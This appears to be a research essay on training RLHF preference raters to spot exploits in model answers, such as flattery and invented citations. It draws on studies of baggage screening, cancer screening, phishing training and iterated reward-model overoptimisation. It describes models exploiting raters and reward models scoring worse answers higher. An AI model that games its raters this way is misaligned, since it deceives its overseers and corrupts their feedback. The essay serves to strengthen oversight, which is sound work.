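Practice with planted targets can make people better at recognising them. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004), 16 young adults searched for knives in a simulated baggage check, with 300 images per session and feedback after each image. They found 71% of the knives in the first session and 80% in the fourth, while false alarms stayed at 4 to 5%. Eye tracking showed that they recognised 89% of the knives they looked at, up from 77%, but were no more likely to look at a knife than before practice.

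Each person had already seen 180 knives before the fourth session, so this improvement was slow. Raters may therefore need more than the Czech estimate of 17 trials for exploits that are hard to see.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

When people search images for rare targets, most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that this teaches people to expect nothing. A project that corrected every comparison but planted no exploits might therefore make its raters less inclined to look for them.

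One remedy is to make the target common for short periods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. People searched 1,000 luggage images without feedback, and only 2% contained a target. At intervals, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained targets, and gave feedback after each image. People then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

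Two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts also raised d′. Chen and Howe's explanation is that bursts can restore d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it.

A shifted threshold doesn't help a rater who is comparing two answers, but bursts could make raters more willing to check. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People then searched for an average of 23 seconds before deciding that an image was empty, compared with 14 seconds without the planted targets, even though the researchers had told them about the planted targets and their purpose. For a preference rater, the equivalent would be looking up a source they would otherwise have trusted.

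Chen and Howe still advised against testing their method in clinics, because neither of their experiments gave convincing evidence that it raised d′. Both experiments were small, with 13 or 14 people doing the initial search.

If bursts had to be frequent, they would take up much of the raters' time. In the 2007 experiment, they made up 29% of the images. Chen and Howe report that the effect fades over a few dozen trials, which would be about three hours of work for the example rater.

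More recent evidence suggests it can last longer. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed judgments by 803 users of a medical labelling app, who decided whether pictures of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. After a block of 80 pictures in which cancer was common and every judgment got feedback, people were more willing to report cancer throughout the next block. The delay between the blocks, which could be a day or more, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on later judgments, so reading a batch of exploiting answers without being told about them may do little to help raters resist later ones. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a similar carry-over among airport screeners, who remained better at spotting threats when threats became rare again.

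**The need for counterexamples.** Practice in which every example contains a fault can teach people to see faults everywhere. In *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) trained students on images of bags, 20%, 50% or 100% of which contained a weapon. They then tested everyone on a set in which 20% of the bags contained unfamiliar weapons. In one experiment, every group practised on 400 bags, so groups with higher rates saw more weapons. In another, every group saw 100 weapons.

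| Training bags with a weapon | Weapons found / false alarms, 400 bags each | Weapons found / false alarms, 100 weapons each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% / 42% | 69% / 33% |
| 50% | 56% / 19% | 59% / 20% |
| 20% | 48% / 17% | 61% / 16% |

In the first experiment, students who had seen a weapon in every bag found the most weapons, but they also raised by far the most false alarms, and their d′ was no better than the other groups'. When every group had seen 100 weapons, the groups no longer differed reliably in the share of weapons they found, so the number of examples seems to have mattered more than the proportion of bags that contained one.

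Each planted pair therefore needs a counterpart in which the answer with the suspect feature is better, for instance because its citation is real. With 17 pairs of each kind, the example rater would need just under three hours to practice on one exploit.

### Why phishing training achieved little

Companies already give employees corrected exposures to scams by sending them fake scam emails. An employee who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake, so the correction is immediate and specific. If such corrections worked well in offices, we might expect them to work for raters too.

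Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation in San Diego. Each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with click rates ranging from under 2% for a fake password notice to 31% for a fake change to vacation policy.

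This looks like evidence against planted exploits, but the employees got very little practice. Only those who clicked saw any training. Across the four training groups, employees averaged about one correction each in eight months, and 43% never got one. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions.

The phishing study therefore tests something close to what the example rater gets now, about one corrected exposure every four weeks. Its effect is also roughly the size we would expect from the Czech experiment. Training lowered the odds of clicking by about 10%, and each trial in the Czech experiment raised the odds of a correct choice by about 5%. Neither result suggests that one correction helps much, and the phishing study doesn't show how much 17 corrections in one afternoon would help.

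Raters also have more reason to pay attention than a nurse who opens an email about vacation policy, because they are paid to judge the text on the screen, while the nurse is trying to get on with other work. A project can require raters to answer a question about each comparison before they see the next one.

Time spent in training may not be enough, however. Ho and colleagues found no sign that employees who spent longer on the training pages clicked on fewer phishing emails afterwards. Employees who completed an interactive exercise with questions about an example email had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later one than others in the interactive groups. For those who completed static pages of advice, the odds of clicking rose by about 18% with each additional page.

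Conscientious people may have been more likely to finish the exercises, which would make the training look better than it was. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, people who finished the static pages should also have done better. This only partly answers the objection, because clicking through a page of advice takes less effort than answering every question. But the result fits the other experiments, in which people improved by making judgments and seeing the answers. Adding a paragraph to a rater's guidelines is more like showing them the static page.

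Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which employees who got training did no better than those who got only emails warning them about the consequences of clicking. Much of the training's benefit may have come from the reminder. If so, a one-line reminder at the start of each shift could help raters about as much as a longer lesson they don't engage with.

Trained employees may click less often because they trust every email less, rather than because they have become better at spotting fake ones. The study recorded clicks on fake messages but not whether trained employees ignored more real ones, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

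### Repeated rounds of training

When raters learn to resist an exploit, the model doesn't improve until developers retrain on the raters' new comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining four times with a small language model, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round.

After the first round, long training made the answers much worse by the standard used to choose between them, even as the reward model's scores rose. This over-optimisation shrank over later rounds because each new reward model had been trained on the kind of answers that its predecessors had overrated. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

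A larger reward model with seven billion parameters made all the choices in this experiment in place of human raters. Whatever it preferred counted as right, so by definition its choices couldn't be wrong, and it didn't learn anything between rounds. The results are good evidence that repeated rounds correct a reward model that predicts its raters badly. But if the raters themselves fall for flattery, a better reward model will predict their mistake more accurately.

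The best method in the experiment was to train each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. This makes sense when old choices are as reliable as new ones, as they were in the simulation, but it works less well when raters have just learned something. Suppose a project has four equal batches of comparisons, and its raters learned to ignore flattery before the last one. In the flattery example, the old batches favor the flattering answer by 3 points and the new one doesn't favor it at all, so the average preference for flattery is still 2.25 points. Training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 2.5, compared with 3.3 if the raters had learned nothing. The project would have to relabel or drop the affected comparisons to get the full benefit of what its raters learned.

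Training may also have to restart from an earlier version of the language model. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted from the original model in every round. When they continued from the latest model, later rounds often failed to undo the damage from earlier ones.

### Keeping experienced raters

The benefit of keeping raters for longer is clearest when a project has a library of planted exploits to teach them with. Practice on 20 exploits, at 85 minutes each, takes about 28 hours, which is 16% of the example rater's time on a six-week contract but 2% of a year's work.

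Raters would need refresher training. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefits of security training had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they had disappeared after one month. If the example rater repeated the whole library every four months, practice would still take less than 6% of the year. Paying raters for the hours they now spend waiting for tasks would remove one reason to leave.

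Keeping the same raters also has a drawback, which is that a core of 20 can't represent how millions of users differ in taste. A project could ask its core to look for false claims and other faults, and ask a larger, changing group about tone and style. This would work best where faults are easy to separate from tone and style, but some faults, such as flattery, aren't.

A stable core of raters may also develop shared blind spots. If each of three raters has an independent 30% chance of being blind to an exploit, all three will be blind to it less than 3% of the time. If they have the same training and look for the same clues, that figure might rise to 30%. Even without shared training, different people often miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 luggage study as evidence that a second searcher adds little, because when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss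 it too.

A project that drills all its raters on the same library could lose the protection that varied clues gave the five experts on AI-written articles. It might keep some of that protection by giving raters different parts of the library, or by regularly adding newcomers who aren't yet used to the model's habits. Neither idea seems to have been tested on preference raters.

### Exploits that nobody has noticed

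Planted pairs, new guidelines and a well-trained core of raters can only cover exploits that somebody has already found. They can help with undiscovered exploits only if what raters learn from the known ones carries over.

Some skill carries over between similar targets. When McCarley and colleagues replaced the familiar knives with new ones in a fifth session, people found 76% of them, compared with 71% of the old knives at the start and 80% after practice. They kept about half of the improvement. A rater who has practised on invented leaflets would probably do better on invented court cases too.

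Practice with one kind of target seems to help much less with a different kind. In the 2007 luggage study, people found a rare tool more often when other tools were common, but seeing a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. The phishing study also suggests this, because most of its monthly emails used a story that the employee hadn't seen before. Trained employees did clearly better on one email about a compromised account, which about 1% of them clicked, compared with 3.4% of the control group. They did no better than anyone else on the email about vacation policy. By analogy, practice against flattery might not help much with selective quotation.

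To find exploits it doesn't yet know about, a project could pick comparisons at random and give a skilled person an hour to check each one, with a search engine, the full source texts and perhaps an AI tool that points out possible errors. If an exploit appears in 3% of comparisons, 100 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 0.5%, the same chance requires about 600 checks, which would take someone working the example rater's hours 20 weeks. Practising on the exploit afterwards would take each rater only 85 minutes.

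These checks could also find exploits that fool the entire rater pool, if an hour is long enough to expose them. Checkers might not recognise a bad answer as part of a pattern until several had turned up, so the real number of checks needed would be higher. The choice of checker also matters, because someone from the same core, trained on the same examples, could spend the whole hour looking for exploits already known to the project.
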